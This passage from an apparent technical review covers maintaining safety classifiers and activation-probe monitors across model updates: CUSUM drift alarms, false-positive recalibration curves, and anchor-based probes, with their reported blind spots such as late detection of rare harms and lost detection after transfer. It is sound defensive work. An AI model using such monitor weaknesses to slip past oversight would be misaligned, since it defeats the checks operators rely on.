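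Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, built such a test into a maintenance routine for safety classifiers, models that label each exchange safe or unsafe. Probes use the classifier's activations to estimate the chance that its label is wrong. A CUSUM test then compares the number of doubtful labels with fixed rates from traffic without drift. When the test raises an alarm, people or a stronger model label a fresh sample, and the operator retrains the probes. The operator deploys the new version only if it keeps detection and false blocks within set limits on labelled cases held back from training. The new kind of misuse becomes part of the reference traffic only after that.

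Sandoval and Topcu left ten categories of harm out of the probes' training, then gradually added each one to the traffic. The test detected all ten in every run, and relabelling and retraining met the limits within the labelling budget in 79 of 100 cases. But by the first alarm, the new category typically made up 11.5% of traffic. That is fast enough to catch a flood of misuse in a small service, but the test would miss the rare harms that most concern large services. The order of steps still seems right, because the alarm needs no labels and nothing is treated as normal until someone has labelled it.

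### Recalibration at each release

The networking company Cisco has made resetting part of every release of its security detectors, so that customers' rules, such as "block at this score", keep their meaning when a detector changes. A setting that flagged 1 in 1,000 requests before an update shouldn't flag 1 in 200, or 1 in 20,000, afterward.

Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, describes the method. The team scores a large set of harmless examples with the new detector, sorts the scores, and estimates the false-positive rate at each one. For the *k*-th highest of *n* scores the estimate is roughly *k*/*n*, with a small correction. A lookup curve then converts raw scores to a fixed scale:

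| Score on the fixed scale | False-positive rate at that cutoff |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.01% |

A customer can log requests at 0.1, raise an alert at 0.3 and block at 0.5, and keep those rules when the underlying raw cutoffs change. Each score on this scale corresponds to a percentile of harmless traffic, so the cutoffs are still norm-referenced. Berlin chose harmless traffic as the reference because it is plentiful and fairly stable, while attacks change quickly and are hard to count.

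The price is a large set of harmless examples. To estimate a false-positive rate *p* to within a fraction *r* of its value, with about 95% confidence, a team needs around

*n* ≈ 4/(*r*²*p*)

examples. For a rate of 0.1%, give or take a quarter, that is 64,000. The 2,995 examples that suffice to certify a rate of at most 0.1% are far fewer, because certification allows the true rate to be well below the target, and here the rate has to stay the same from one release to the next.

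Berlin tested the method on credit-card fraud, using 59,706 legitimate transactions to build the curve and 139,315 others to check it. For target false-positive rates from 10% to 0.1%, the measured rates were within 2.3% of the target in relative terms. At a target of 0.01%, the relative error was 7.2%, but that estimate is based on 13 false alarms. Raw scores would have been a poor basis for customers' rules even in this one detector, because the cutoff was 0.02 for a 0.1% false-positive rate and 0.9993 for a 0.01% rate.

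This is a good test of the curve but an easy test of the promise behind it. Both sets of transactions came from the same data, so harmless traffic couldn't drift between them, and there was only one detector, so there was no second release to compare. Shire and Kim's resets are better evidence that the approach works for activation probes after a real update. Berlin also keeps detection separate from the curve. A new detector could lose half its detection rate and still have a perfect curve, so a team has to compare the old and new detectors at the same false-positive rate before a release.

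### Scores relative to anchor examples

A different approach is to make the score itself less sensitive to updates. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each text by how its activation compares with those of a few hundred fixed examples, called anchors. For each anchor *a*ᵢ they compute the angle

*r*ᵢ = arccos( *h*(*x*)·*h*(*a*ᵢ) / (|*h*(*x*)| |*h*(*a*ᵢ)|) )

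where *h*(*x*) is the activation for text *x* and the bars mean length. The probe reads the list of angles instead of the activation.

Suppose a text has activation (1, 0) and an anchor has (1, 1), so the angle between them is 45 degrees. If an update rotates everything by 90 degrees, they become (0, 1) and (−1, 1). The angle is still 45 degrees, but the output of an ordinary probe that reads the first number of the text's activation would fall from 1 to 0. If the update instead shifts both activations by adding (1, 1), they become (2, 1) and (2, 2), and the angle shrinks to about 18 degrees. Shifts were a large part of what Shire and Kim found, so angles alone can't be expected to hold a cutoff steady.

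Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen models to refuse harmful requests and tested probes trained before the change. Ordinary probes lost between 4.8 and 9.8 points of AUROC (on a scale of 0 to 100). Anchored probes that combined six layers lost between 0.1 and 4.2 points. But anchored probes that used a single layer did worse than ordinary ones on the larger model in all four tests, losing up to 13 points. Much of the benefit may therefore come from combining layers.

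The rotation argument also requires the operator to run the anchors through the updated model, so that they rotate with everything else. For the six-layer probes, rerunning the anchors made little difference in some tests and gave clearly worse results in others, increasing one loss from 3.6 to 6.5 points. The best results mostly came from comparing new activations with the anchors' old ones, which suggests that cancelling a rotation isn't the main reason the method works.

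Anchored probes can even be moved between unrelated models, but they detect less. In one such test, AUROC fell from 99.8 to 89.0, and the detection rate at 10% false positives fell further, from 99.5% to 76.0%. The fine-tuning results include only AUROC, so they don't show whether a frozen cutoff would have kept its false-positive rate. Until someone measures that, an operator who uses anchors should still rescore the stored harmless prompts after every update.
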